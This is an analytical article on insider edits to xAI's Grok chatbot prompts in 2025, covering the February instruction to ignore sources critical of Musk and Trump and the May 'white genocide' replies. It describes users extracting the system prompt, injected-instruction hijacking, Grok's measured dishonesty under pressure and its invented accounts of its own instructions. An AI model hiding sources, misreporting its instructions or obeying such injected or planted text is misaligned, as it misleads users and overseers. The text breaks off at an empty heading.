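# Unauthorized and unreviewed changes to Grok's behavior at xAI in 2025

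## How Grok's behavior is set and who can change it

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI released the first version that November. By 2025 people could use Grok on its own website, in phone apps and on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Musk had bought the network in 2022, and xAI acquired it in 2025, so one company under one owner ran both the chatbot and the network where many people came across it. The company was called xAI throughout 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. It became SpaceXAI in July, as Engadget reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand*.

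Grok's behavior changed abruptly in February, May and July of 2025, and each time xAI attributed the change to an edit made inside the company. How believable that explanation is depends on what an edit can change. A chatbot's behavior has several sources, and different people can change each one.

### From a tagged post to a public reply

The name "Grok" covers more than one product. On the website and in the apps, users chat privately with an assistant. X also has the @grok bot, an account that replies publicly when someone tags it and has its own prompt and code. Both products use a language model, a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. Its only input is the text that other software supplies.

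A reader might respond to a post claiming that a city has banned bicycles with "@grok is this true?" Code detects the tag and determines whether the account gets a reply. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tracked the bot's public traffic from August to November 2025 and found that it answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it.

The code then collects the thread. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 requests and their replies, found that 79.8% of the requests came inside existing threads, where a question like "is this true?" can't be understood without the posts above it. So the model's input usually includes other users' posts alongside xAI's instructions.

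The next step appears in a template that xAI published for the bot in May 2025, reproduced in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site. The template has one slot for the user's question and another for an "analysis" of the post, which the code has already obtained, apparently from a first call to the model together with a web search. Fixed instructions around the slots tell the model to reply in the language of the question, use at most 750 characters, be "extremely skeptical", and treat the analysis as "a first-pass internet search" and not as Grok's own beliefs. The code fills the slots, sends the whole text to the model and posts the reply under the bot's name.

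Those fixed instructions are the system prompt, text that the developer writes and places before the user's message. In the bot's template, most of the instructions come after the question, but they serve the same purpose. The model does not learn from one reply to the next, so the code has to send the prompt again with every request.

An upstream code path is software that runs before the model and assembles the text the model will read. A change there can alter the prompt without any edit to the template file. For example, the template for the chat assistant, in the same collection, contains sentences about memory that the code includes only when a setting named "enable_memory" is on, and a slot named "dynamic_prompt" for text from elsewhere in the system. Whoever changes the setting or fills the slot changes Grok's instructions. In the statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot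 Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI attributed the July episode to an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" that was "independent of the underlying language model".

### What one added line does

Here is an invented prompt, much shorter than a real one:

> You reply to posts on a social network.
> Be brief and neutral.
> Thread: (the code inserts the posts here)
> Question: (the code inserts the user's words here)

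Now an employee adds a fifth line: "Point out that tea is healthier than coffee." Every later request includes the line, though the employee hasn't changed the model or singled out any user. Because post-training has taught the model to follow instructions, tea may turn up in the answer about bicycles. If the employee had written "When someone asks about hot drinks, point out that tea is healthier", every request would still include the line, but almost nobody would see its effect. How soon anyone notices an edit thus depends a lot on its wording.

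Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts tagging the bot in the last seven days of August 2025. If the bot answered 62% of them, it posted about 26,000 replies an hour. The figure for the spring was probably lower, because xAI only opened the bot to all X users in early August. A typical reply reaches few people. Half of those in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, and the median in *Asking Grok* was 44. An odd reply can easily go unnoticed, but the replies are public, so anyone who suspects a pattern can collect them. Private chats in the app leave no public record.

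### The layers compared

xAI does not rely on the prompt alone. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) lists safety training, system prompts, and filters on what users send and what the model returns. Initial training and the posts that the code retrieves also shape the answer. The times in the table are typical of the industry and are not measurements at xAI.

| Layer | Time for a change | Access it takes | Visibility from outside | Undoing it |
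|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Months | Research staff and a very large number of chips | Only through testing | Train again or return to an older model |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | Research staff with access to training | Only through testing | Restore an earlier saved copy |
| System prompt | Minutes | Permission to edit the prompt or the code that assembles it | Anyone can read it if the company publishes it or a user extracts it | Delete the line |
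| Retrieved posts and search results | Minutes | An account on X or a web page | The posts are public, the code's selection of them is not | Remove the post, change the search or add an instruction |
| Output filters | Hours to days | Engineers who run the filter | Missing or refused replies | Switch the filter off |

Initial training gives the model its language ability and general knowledge. The training data for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, included public internet text, data from other companies, data from users and contractors, and data that xAI generated, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Developers don't use this stage to fix bad answers overnight.

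Post-training then shapes the model's manner and values. The model produces answers, people or other models grade them (or a program checks them, where a right answer exists), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make highly graded answers more likely. This produces dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in a certain way across many inputs. A disposition remains after someone deletes the system prompt. It also isn't stored as readable text, so an outsider who suspects one has to ask the model many questions and compare the answers.

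Editing the system prompt is a quick but crude way to change a chatbot's behavior. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that it can alter behavior without a full update. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that two computer scientists see a prompt edit as the way to change a bot's output extremely fast and with no regard for the rest of the system. The article contrasts this with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's chatbot whose developers had altered the model's internal workings so that it brought up the Golden Gate Bridge at every opportunity.

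Editing the system prompt is a quick and crude way to change Grok's behavior, but it can have a strong effect. In Grok 4's model card, xAI credits the system prompt with "sharply" reducing both deception and political bias. The card gives only one score per test, with no score for the model without the prompt, so readers can't use it to check the size of the effect. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time, presumably with the prompt in place. xAI's framework sets the limit for release at 50%. Part of that narrow margin seems to depend on a few sentences in the prompt that an employee could delete in a minute.

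Retrieved text is the only layer that people outside the company can change. The model card says that earlier versions of Grok were susceptible to "hijacking via injected instructions", which means that a stranger could write a command into a post or web page and the model might follow it. Retrieved text can also change Grok's behavior without anyone intending it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about itself. xAI responded by editing the prompt.

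Filters act last and have a narrow scope. xAI's framework describes classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, which check conversations for topics such as the steps toward a biological weapon and return a brief refusal. A filter can block an answer but cannot make the model express a different opinion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a July 2025 statement in which xAI said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like an output filter, though the statement did not name the mechanism.

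It is rarely possible to tell from a single reply which layer produced it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that training, instructions and the material Grok aggregates all likely contributed to the July posts. Timing helps somewhat, because a behavior that appears in thousands of conversations within an hour and vanishes as fast is more likely to come from the prompt or the upstream code than from training. But timing is not conclusive, since a company can train a new model quietly for weeks and then swap it in within minutes.

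### Code review and how it fails

An insider here means anyone with legitimate access to the systems that set the model's behavior, from an engineer to the owner. Companies usually check insiders who write software through code review, which requires a second person to read and approve a change before it goes live. Software teams keep their code in a shared repository that records who changed what and when. An engineer prepares a change in a separate copy, and a reviewer reads the lines added and removed, asks questions, and approves or rejects the change. The company can configure the repository to block any change that lacks this approval. Prompts are text files, so they can go through the same procedure.

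The simplest way for a review requirement to fail is for someone to skip the review. Administrators can often override the requirement, because a company needs some way to repair an outage when no reviewer is available. A prompt may also be stored on a settings page that the requirement doesn't cover.

A reviewer may also approve a change without much thought. This is more likely with prompts than with code, because a line of plain English looks harmless and a reviewer cannot tell from reading it how a model will respond across millions of questions. The tea line, for example, looks like a minor point about nutrition. A careful reviewer would run a few hundred sample questions through the old and new prompts and compare the answers, which takes far longer than reading one sentence.

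The last failure can happen to a careful reviewer too, because the damage may lie in a file that isn't in the list of changes. For example, an engineer might switch a setting from off to on, which causes the code to add a paragraph that somebody wrote a year ago and everyone has forgotten. The reviewer would see only a one-word change, even though the model would now receive a new paragraph of instructions. The reviewer could find that paragraph only by reading the full text that the code assembles.

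### Unauthorized and unreviewed changes

A change is unauthorized if the person who made it lacked permission under the company's own rules, and unreviewed if no second person adequately checked it before release. A change can be one without being the other, but people confuse the two because a lone employee acting in secret would usually make a change that is both.

Authorization and review are separate requirements. If a head of product with full authority over the prompt rewrites it without showing anyone, the change is authorized but unreviewed. At a company whose rules reserve political instructions for a policy team, one engineer might write such an instruction and another might read it closely, test it and approve it. That change has been properly reviewed, but the engineers had no right to make it. Even a change that meets both requirements can turn out badly if the reviewer tested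 the wrong questions.

Showing that a change was unreviewed also takes different evidence from showing that it was unauthorized. The shared store would normally show whether a second person checked a change. Whether the author had permission depends on the company's own rules, which outsiders seldom see. An owner who can rewrite those rules, or give the order himself, will almost never make an unauthorized change, however few people review it first.

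xAI's first explanation in 2025 shows how much can hang on this. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, wrote that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", in a post that Willison preserved after its deletion. Taken at face value, that describes an unreviewed change. Whether it was also unauthorized depends on whether xAI had a rule that required the employee to ask, and Babuschkin's sentence leaves that open.

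## February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump

An xAI employee added one line, "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation," to the instructions for Grok 3, which the company had released on 17 February 2025. Users found the line on Sunday, 23 February. Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, wrote the same day that the company had removed it.

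Musk had promoted Grok 3 as a "maximally truth-seeking AI" and an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke", but within days of its release users were posting answers that criticized him and his political ally, President Donald Trump. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Grok listed Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and in other conversations it called Musk the biggest source of misinformation. Babuschkin called the death-penalty answer a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI added a line to the prompt to keep Grok from commenting on such cases. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, noted that the line had appeared between 20 and 21 February and that users could get around it by slightly rewording the question. By that weekend, xAI had already responded to one viral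 embarrassment by hurriedly adding a line to the prompt, and the employee responded to another the same way.

### How users found the line and what it did

VentureBeat reported that an X user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of the instruction. According to eWeek, a user had obtained it by asking Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when answering the question "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that users also saw the instruction after switching on the "Think" setting, which displays the text the model writes while working toward an answer.

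There is no real doubt that the line existed, because Babuschkin confirmed the change. A chatbot's account of its own prompt would be weak evidence alone, since a model can write plausible instructions that it never received. Babuschkin gave no date for the edit in the posts that reporters quoted. If the employee was reacting to answers from Grok 3, the line was live for six days at most.

In a post that Latin Times (2025) reproduced, Walls said the line was in the "part of the Grok prompt that returns search results". Grok 3 could search before answering, and *Go Grok Yourself* prints a copy of its main prompt from 18 February that lists searching the web and posts on X among its tools. The added line was an instruction on what to do with the results.

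Suppose a search on the disinformation question returns ten items. Six name Musk, one names an anonymous account, and three discuss the problem in general. Without the added instruction, the model would probably answer "Musk" and cite some of the six. With it, the model has to rely on the other four, which barely answer the question. The model still has whatever it learned about Musk in training, but it has to ignore most of the current evidence.

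*Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok wrote that it lacked "enough current data" to name the biggest spreader of misinformation, but added that Musk was "a notable contender" because of his reach and influence. The missing data were probably the sources it had been told to ignore, while the remark about Musk could have come from training. A user who read only the answer would have assumed that the search had found little. A ban on naming Musk would have been easier to spot, because Grok would have refused the question or left out an obvious name.

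The instruction was also only a request in plain English, so a persistent user could get the model to ignore it. VentureBeat reports that Walls briefly did this and got Grok to write a profane rebuke addressed to Musk and Trump.

### Babuschkin's account

Babuschkin explained the episode in posts and replies on X. Windows Central's *Elon was not involved at any point* (2025) copied the longest one before it was deleted, and The Independent quoted much of it, so the wording is not in doubt.

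Babuschkin said the employee had asked nobody for confirmation. In a reply that eWeek quotes, he also said the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". That motive fits the events of the week, but Babuschkin is the only source for it. xAI had not responded to Nolan (2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*) or Jones when their articles appeared.

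Babuschkin also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left in 2018 and was suing the company by 2025, so the detail pointed readers toward a rival. Outsiders couldn't check it because Babuschkin didn't name the employee. The employee's background also explains little, since Babuschkin had himself worked at OpenAI, as MacRumors noted.

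Babuschkin wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point". This is the hardest part of his account to test, because the evidence would be in private messages and conversations. Babuschkin worked for Musk and had an obvious reason to protect him, but Nolan and Jones reported no evidence that Musk had ordered the change. Mowshowitz still thought it natural to assume, given Musk's management style, that Musk or another leader had demanded an immediate fix. He also suggested "anticipatory compliance", in which an employee does what the boss seems to want without waiting for an order. He had no direct evidence for either idea, but the second is consistent with everything Babuschkin wrote, because it would not have required Musk's involvement.

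At the time, Musk was also leading the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration body charged with cutting federal spending. According to VentureBeat, Walls argued that instructions shielding Musk and Trump from criticism might therefore raise questions under the First Amendment, which restricts government interference with speech.

Babuschkin said xAI "immediately reverted" the line once users pointed it out. Grok's later answers support the claim that the line was gone, though they can't show how quickly xAI acted. By 24 February Nolan had put similar questions to Grok, which answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation" but was not the "top dog". MacRumors found Grok mentioning Musk and Trump again by 25 February. On 3 March, Jones reported that Grok "unequivocally" answered "Elon Musk".

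Jones also asked Grok whether it had ever received such an instruction. Grok first denied it, then called the episode "a blip". Neither reply is strong evidence, because the model has no record of earlier prompts and could have been drawing on news coverage.

Babuschkin also argued that "the system is working as it should". He wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do. The Decoder objected that the prompt told Grok never to display the prompt. Babuschkin replied that this instruction only kept Grok from accidentally including the prompt in its answers. Mowshowitz found that partly plausible but asked why xAI hadn't told Grok to discuss its guidelines only on request.

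Babuschkin's argument has some merit, since users did catch the line within days. But they caught it after release, and on a question many were already asking. A similar line about an obscure company or a local election could have stayed in place much longer. The prompt was also "open" only in the sense that users could get Grok to reveal it. xAI did not start publishing its prompts until May.

### Whether anyone reviewed the change

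Reports differ on how the line got past xAI's staff. In the posts that reporters quoted directly, Babuschkin said the employee had not asked for confirmation, and he did not mention reviewers. eWeek paraphrases him as saying that code reviewers missed the change. The Decoder, also paraphrasing him, writes that the review process reportedly missed it before a larger update went live.

The two versions imply different weaknesses at xAI. If the employee put the line straight into the live prompt, xAI let one person change Grok's public behavior alone. If the line went out in a larger update, xAI had a review step, but a reviewer either missed or didn't question a sentence that protected the company's owner.

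Babuschkin's word "push" fits both versions, because engineers use it for sending a change to a shared repository, where a review may follow, and also for releasing a change to users. His phrase "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" sounds more like a direct edit, because submitting code for review is a way of asking. But he also wrote that he wished the employee had "talked to me or asked for confirmation", so he may have meant a conversation with a manager before the normal review.

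Babuschkin's posts therefore don't establish whether a reviewer ever had the line on screen, though the change was unreviewed in either version. His other remarks don't show that it was also unauthorized. He called it "obviously not in line with our values", but he cited no rule that the employee had broken, and Jones reports that he said the employee would keep the job. xAI made a stronger claim about the May incident, saying that someone had circumvented its review process.

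Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" Another user, Chet Long, replied that of course they could not and that Babuschkin was doing "damage control". VentureBeat quotes both men, but neither offered evidence about xAI's procedures in February.

Other critics objected to blaming the employee. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused xAI's management of "throwing an employee under the bus". Soto was hardly neutral, since he worked for a competitor and had posted proof that he turned down an xAI recruiter, but Babuschkin had told a large audience where the employee used to work. Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly. But he rejected the excuse that the employee didn't yet understand xAI's culture, because a company that lets such people push a new prompt on their own has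 chosen to run that risk. He also repeated a question from the policy writer Dean Ball, who asked how people would react to finding an instruction in OpenAI's prompt not to criticize Joe Biden or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Babuschkin answered that critics were "over-indexing" on one employee's action, meaning they gave it too much weight. "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes", he added, according to eWeek. This reply was kinder to the employee than his earlier posts, but it didn't answer De Kraker's question. Mowshowitz's criticism holds even if Babuschkin's account is entirely true, because a new employee's poor judgment in writing the line doesn't explain how it reached the public.

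### The softer answers in April

On 13 April The Decoder reported that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both now answered that the largest source was difficult to identify, even when the tester rephrased the question or followed up. Grok also questioned the definition of misinformation and suggested that the label might cover opinions outside a "mainstream narrative", which The Decoder saw as an echo of Musk's arguments. Its answers about climate change and Trump's effect on democracy were also cautious. However, Grok 3 still said that Trump's rhetoric risked legitimizing Russian disinformation.

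The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) returned to these tests in May. It reported that, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed, and suggested that xAI might be using other controls, such as output probability calibration and fine-tuning. The article also says the answers "remained" softened after xAI removed the February line. Jones's test contradicts that, because Grok was naming Musk without qualification in early March. The softening probably began between then and mid-April, so it is unlikely to be a lingering effect of the February edit.

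Output probability calibration would mean changing how likely the model is to choose particular words, for example by making "Musk" less likely after certain questions. This explains the April answers poorly, because suppressing a name might make a reply evasive but would not produce an argument about the meaning of misinformation or change the tone of answers about the climate.

Fine-tuning, a form of post-training on selected examples, fits better because it can change a model's manner across many subjects. There was also some reason to expect it. Jones cites a late-February Business Insider report, based on internal documents and employee interviews, that xAI was training Grok to promote right-wing beliefs and suppress "woke" ones. But such a broad political adjustment need not have targeted this question, and ordinary updates could have had the same effect. At Grok 3's launch, xAI said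 it would update the model "daily", according to Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*. A revision meant to make answers more balanced could easily have made them vaguer about Musk.

Training does not easily explain why Grok 2 changed as well. Either xAI retrained the older model along with the new one, or there was a change to something else the models shared. Search results are an obvious candidate. Willison observed in February that Grok on X apparently searched for relevant posts for every reply. By April those searches could have returned weeks of argument about the February episode, including posts disputing that Musk spread misinformation, and this could have changed Grok's answers without any edit to the prompt or the model. A change to the code that selects results, or to instructions that xAI did not count as part of "the prompt", would also have reached both models.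 In April, outsiders had no published prompt to check xAI's statement against.

Chance probably also played a part. A model picks its words partly at random, and The Decoder had noted in February that Grok's answers varied from one attempt to the next. If Grok gave the cautious answer half the time, five separate conversations would all produce it about 3% of the time. The article does not give the number of tests. Follow-up questions within one conversation are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model's input includes its earlier answer and it tends to stay consistent with it. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain similar answers from two models and on several related subjects. It is also unclear whether the shift lasted. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), published in July, mentions that Grok had called Musk "the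 top misinformation spreader on X", but it gives no date for that answer.

Something at xAI or in the search results had probably changed by mid-April, but the tests do not show what changed or whether anyone meant to protect Musk. A tester could have narrowed the possibilities by asking the question in a hundred new conversations with search on and a hundred with it off. If the caution had disappeared without search, the likely cause would have been the retrieved posts or the instructions attached to them. If it had persisted, training would have been a more plausible cause. Only xAI could have compared the March and April versions of the model directly. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for xAI to be more open about controls other than the prompt.

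## May 2025: the unauthorized prompt change about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, the @grok bot answered questions about baseball, television and the Pope, then discussed "white genocide" in South Africa in the same replies. The following evening, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt and bypassed the company's review process. This was a more serious charge than Babuschkin had made in February, when he said only that an employee had failed to ask for confirmation.

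### From the edit to the statement

South Africa was already in the news that week. On 12 May, President Trump announced that a first group of Afrikaners, white South Africans of mainly Dutch descent, had arrived in the United States as refugees from what he called a genocide.

xAI put the edit at about 3:15 AM "PST" on 14 May. California was on daylight time, so the company probably meant 3:15 on local clocks, which was 6:15 in New York. Read literally, "PST" would make it an hour later. According to The Decoder, Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, was the first to document the replies, later that day. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* reports that its journalists got similar replies from several accounts, so the screenshots going around were not fakes.

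Some articles imply that the off-topic answers began before 3:15 AM on 14 May, the time xAI gave. SiliconANGLE's *XAI’s chatbot Grok just went on the fritz* (2025), updated on the evening of 14 May, dates them to "the last few days". The Daily Beast wrote that they had been appearing "since at least yesterday", and cited NBC News, which had found more than 20 of them in several days of Grok's posts. These phrases are too vague to contradict xAI. Grok had also answered genuine questions about South Africa earlier in the week, and a reporter could have confused those answers with the off-topic ones. An off-topic reply from before 3:15 AM would show that xAI had the time wrong, but the examples Toler documented are from 14 May.

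xAI did not say when it removed the line from Grok's prompt. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* describes the replies as lasting "a few hours" and filling the afternoon, but that is probably how long people were noticing them. If the edit went live at 6:15 a.m. in New York, it had been in place for almost six hours by noon. On Thursday, Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, asked Grok about the genocide claim, and it called the claim "widely debunked".

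Platformer reported that many of the replies were deleted, and The Decoder suspected that X had deleted them systematically. Mostly screenshots and quotations survive, so outsiders can't work out what share of the bot's replies mentioned South Africa. The 20 or so that NBC News found were surely a small part of the total, since the bot was answering far more posts than a reporter could read.

xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, 15 May, California time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp of 4:50 AM UTC on 16 May, which was 9:50 on Thursday evening in California. That is why The Decoder and some other outlets date the statement to 16 May. By then xAI had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer.

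### The replies and the claim they repeated

One user asked how many times the American television company HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then started a new paragraph about "white genocide". Grok wrote that some people cited farm attacks as evidence of it, while courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime, and said it was "skeptical of both narratives". Another user asked Grok to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok's explanation included advice to "team up in creative mode", but it then devoted nearly half of its reply to South Africa. Nolan and Smith reproduce both exchanges.

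When a baseball podcast asked about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok wrote one sentence about him and three about South Africa, according to 404 Media. CNN's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot brought up ‘white genocide’ in unrelated queries* reports another case, in which the user had only asked Grok to talk like a pirate.

"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory about a supposed plot to exterminate white populations through violence and immigration. The South African version holds that attackers murder white farmers because of their race, and that "Kill the Boer", a song from the struggle against apartheid, encourages them. Attacks on farms do happen, but Nolan and Smith cite South African police data suggesting that they affect all racial groups and that theft is the motive in the vast majority of cases. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty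 Law Center, an American civil rights organization, which found that white people were about 9% of South Africa's population and a smaller share of its murder victims. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* notes that a South African court had also dismissed the genocide claim.

### How one instruction could affect every subject

Like the invented line about tea, a sentence about South Africa in the bot's prompt would have reached the model with every question, including the one about HBO. If the sentence was among the instructions that follow the user's question in the bot's template, the model read the HBO question and then a statement about South Africa, perhaps with no indication that the statement applied only to some conversations.

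Grok introduced its digressions with phrases like "Regarding" and "On the South Africa topic", as a person would when turning to the second of two questions. It seems to have treated the added text as part of the user's request. Including a condition in that text, such as "if the user asks about farm attacks in South Africa", would probably have prevented most of the off-topic replies.

Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, told 404 Media that models sometimes react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with others. He added that if a prompt edit was the cause, xAI had released it without enough testing. Trying the new prompt on a handful of ordinary questions would probably have exposed the problem. Discussing Grok's behavior in July, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language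 models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" because they are still only predicting the next word.

Conflicting instructions may also explain why Grok's replies were so noncommittal. Grok kept raising the genocide claim, but it usually presented the claim as disputed and mentioned the courts that had rejected it. Its published prompt includes an instruction to be "extremely skeptical", and it had presumably learned the mainstream account of South African crime in training. If the edit instructed Grok to endorse the claim, it would have conflicted with both.

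### Other possible causes

While xAI stayed silent, outsiders had to infer the cause from Grok's replies. The replies had started suddenly, kept returning to farm attacks and the song, and stopped within a day. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that they looked like the result of "a recently applied patch". He hoped they weren't, because it would be very bad if the people who controlled widely used AI systems "editorialized on the fly".

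Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, thought xAI was simply adding text about "white genocide" to whatever users sent. He told 404 Media that changing the model itself would have been subtler, affecting only relevant questions, but would have taken much longer.

His argument about relevance is not conclusive. Riedl pointed out that fine-tuning can also make a model apply a newly learned pattern far too widely, a failure called overfitting. The timing does not exclude retraining either, since xAI could have swapped in a new model overnight and then swapped it back. But training a new model would have taken a lot of work, and a few test questions would have exposed the problem. The reports also all concern the bot on X, and a fault in a model that the app also used would probably have appeared in the app too.

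Riedl also raised the possibility that xAI had amplified the concept inside the model, as Anthropic did when it made Golden Gate Claude. He said nobody does that by accident. Grok's replies do not look much like Golden Gate Claude's, though. When a user asked Golden Gate Claude how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, so the bridge was part of the answer. Grok answered the question about HBO normally and then changed the subject, which suggests that it was responding to separate pieces of text.

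Poisoned data is text planted for a model to learn or retrieve. Planted training data would have had no effect until xAI trained a model on it, so this explanation has the same difficulties as retraining. Planted posts could have worked faster, because Grok reads posts on X before answering, but a search about HBO should not return posts about South African farms. By Thursday, X was also full of posts about Grok and "white genocide". If retrieved posts had been the cause, the behavior should have got worse that day, but it had stopped. A fault in the search code that attached the same few posts to every request would fit the timing better, but xAI never said there was one.

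Users could not easily have produced the pattern themselves. A command that someone plants in a thread affects only requests whose input includes that post. Unrelated users asked about the Pope, a shortstop and a streaming service in separate threads, and CNBC got the same behavior from several accounts.

A prompt edit therefore fits the evidence best. But a change to upstream code that inserted the same text into each request would have looked the same from outside, and only xAI could say which it was.

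### Grok's own account of its instructions

Many people first heard from Grok itself that it had been given an instruction about South Africa. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) describes a thread about a congressional hearing in which a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, spread misinformation. Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy, then said it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real" and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated.

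Grok's explanations varied. It told Nolan and Smith that an explicit instruction from "my creators at xAI" had overridden its usual attention to relevance. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* reports that it also blamed a fine-tuning update for giving the topic too much weight. When CNBC asked on Thursday, Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to promote harmful ideologies. After xAI's statement appeared, Grok blamed "some rogue employee", according to VentureBeat.

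On Wednesday, the model's input presumably included the added instruction, so Grok could have repeated it accurately. But the input also included the thread, where users often asked who had told Grok to talk about South Africa, and models readily write explanations that fit such questions. By Thursday, the instruction was probably gone, and the model keeps no record of earlier prompts. So the long apology Grok gave Nolan and Smith could have drawn on posts and news reports about the incident, including Grok's own earlier replies.

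The Kennedy reply is better evidence than the apology because Grok wrote it while the behavior was still going on, in answer to a question unrelated to instructions. It may still be a loose paraphrase, and it doesn't show who wrote the instruction.

Grok gave Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist, what it presented as the text of the change, and she shared it. According to The Decoder, the text told Grok to be broadly skeptical of "mainstream narratives" and to question established data. Platformer warned readers not to trust it, since all chatbots make things up, "Grok in particular". The text matches Grok's replies, but a prompt that Grok had invented to explain them would match too.

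On Wednesday, a user could have tested whether Grok was copying its instructions or inventing them by asking for them in several new conversations, without mentioning South Africa. If Grok had returned the same unusual wording each time, it would probably have been copying, because invented wording would have varied. Nobody outside xAI could run that test after the company removed the line. In February, Babuschkin had confirmed the change users found, but in May xAI confirmed that an instruction had existed without releasing its wording. It posted its prompts on GitHub only after restoring the earlier version.

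### What xAI said and what it left out

According to the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, the change was to the "Grok response bot's prompt on X". This is probably true, because it fits the pattern of the replies and what Guzdial and Riedl thought most likely before xAI commented. It was also embarrassing to admit, and xAI could have blamed a technical fault if it had wanted an easy excuse.

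xAI then said that the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It did not name the topic, so a reader who had missed the news would not have learned that it was South Africa, or which side the instruction favored. The description also fits only half of what happened. Users complained mainly that Grok was giving the response on every topic. xAI was presumably describing what the author of the edit had wanted, and it didn't explain why the effect spread so far.

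xAI also said the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". This is the basis for calling the change unauthorized, but outsiders have only xAI's word that it broke policy, because the company didn't cite a particular one. xAI may have had a rule against political instructions in the prompt, or the only relevant rule may have been that a second person must review each change. If it was only the review rule, the author violated policy just by getting around review, and the statement doesn't establish that the author lacked permission in any other sense.

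xAI was clearest about the review. It said that it had an "existing code review process for prompt changes" and that this process "was circumvented". In the same passage it promised measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". At least one person, then, could do so until 14 May. Either xAI had been trusting its staff to follow a written rule, or it had a technical block with some way around it, such as an administrator's override. A misused override would be a smaller failure than having no block at all.

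xAI also said it had carried out "a thorough investigation". The statement appeared less than two days after the edit, and the company published no findings apart from the statement itself. It spent most of the remaining text on promises to publish its prompts, tighten review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

VentureBeat noted that xAI had given no names and no technical detail about the change or how it got past the approval process. Several omissions matter for judging the explanation:

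- **The person.** xAI never said outright that an employee made the change. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* and other coverage attributed it to one, but the statement mentions employees only in the promise about future reviews. That promise would make little sense if an outside hacker had been responsible, so the author was very probably an insider. A company that can date an edit to the minute also usually has a log showing which account made it, so xAI probably knew more than it published.
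- **The motive.** In February, Babuschkin had at least offered one.
- **The wording.** Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the author wanted Grok to endorse the genocide claim or to present it as an open question.
- **The way around review.** An override, a stolen password and a settings page outside the review system would each need a different repair.
- **Any consequence.** Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved.

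xAI also did not mention the deleted replies, or say who had removed them.

### The suspicion that fell on Musk

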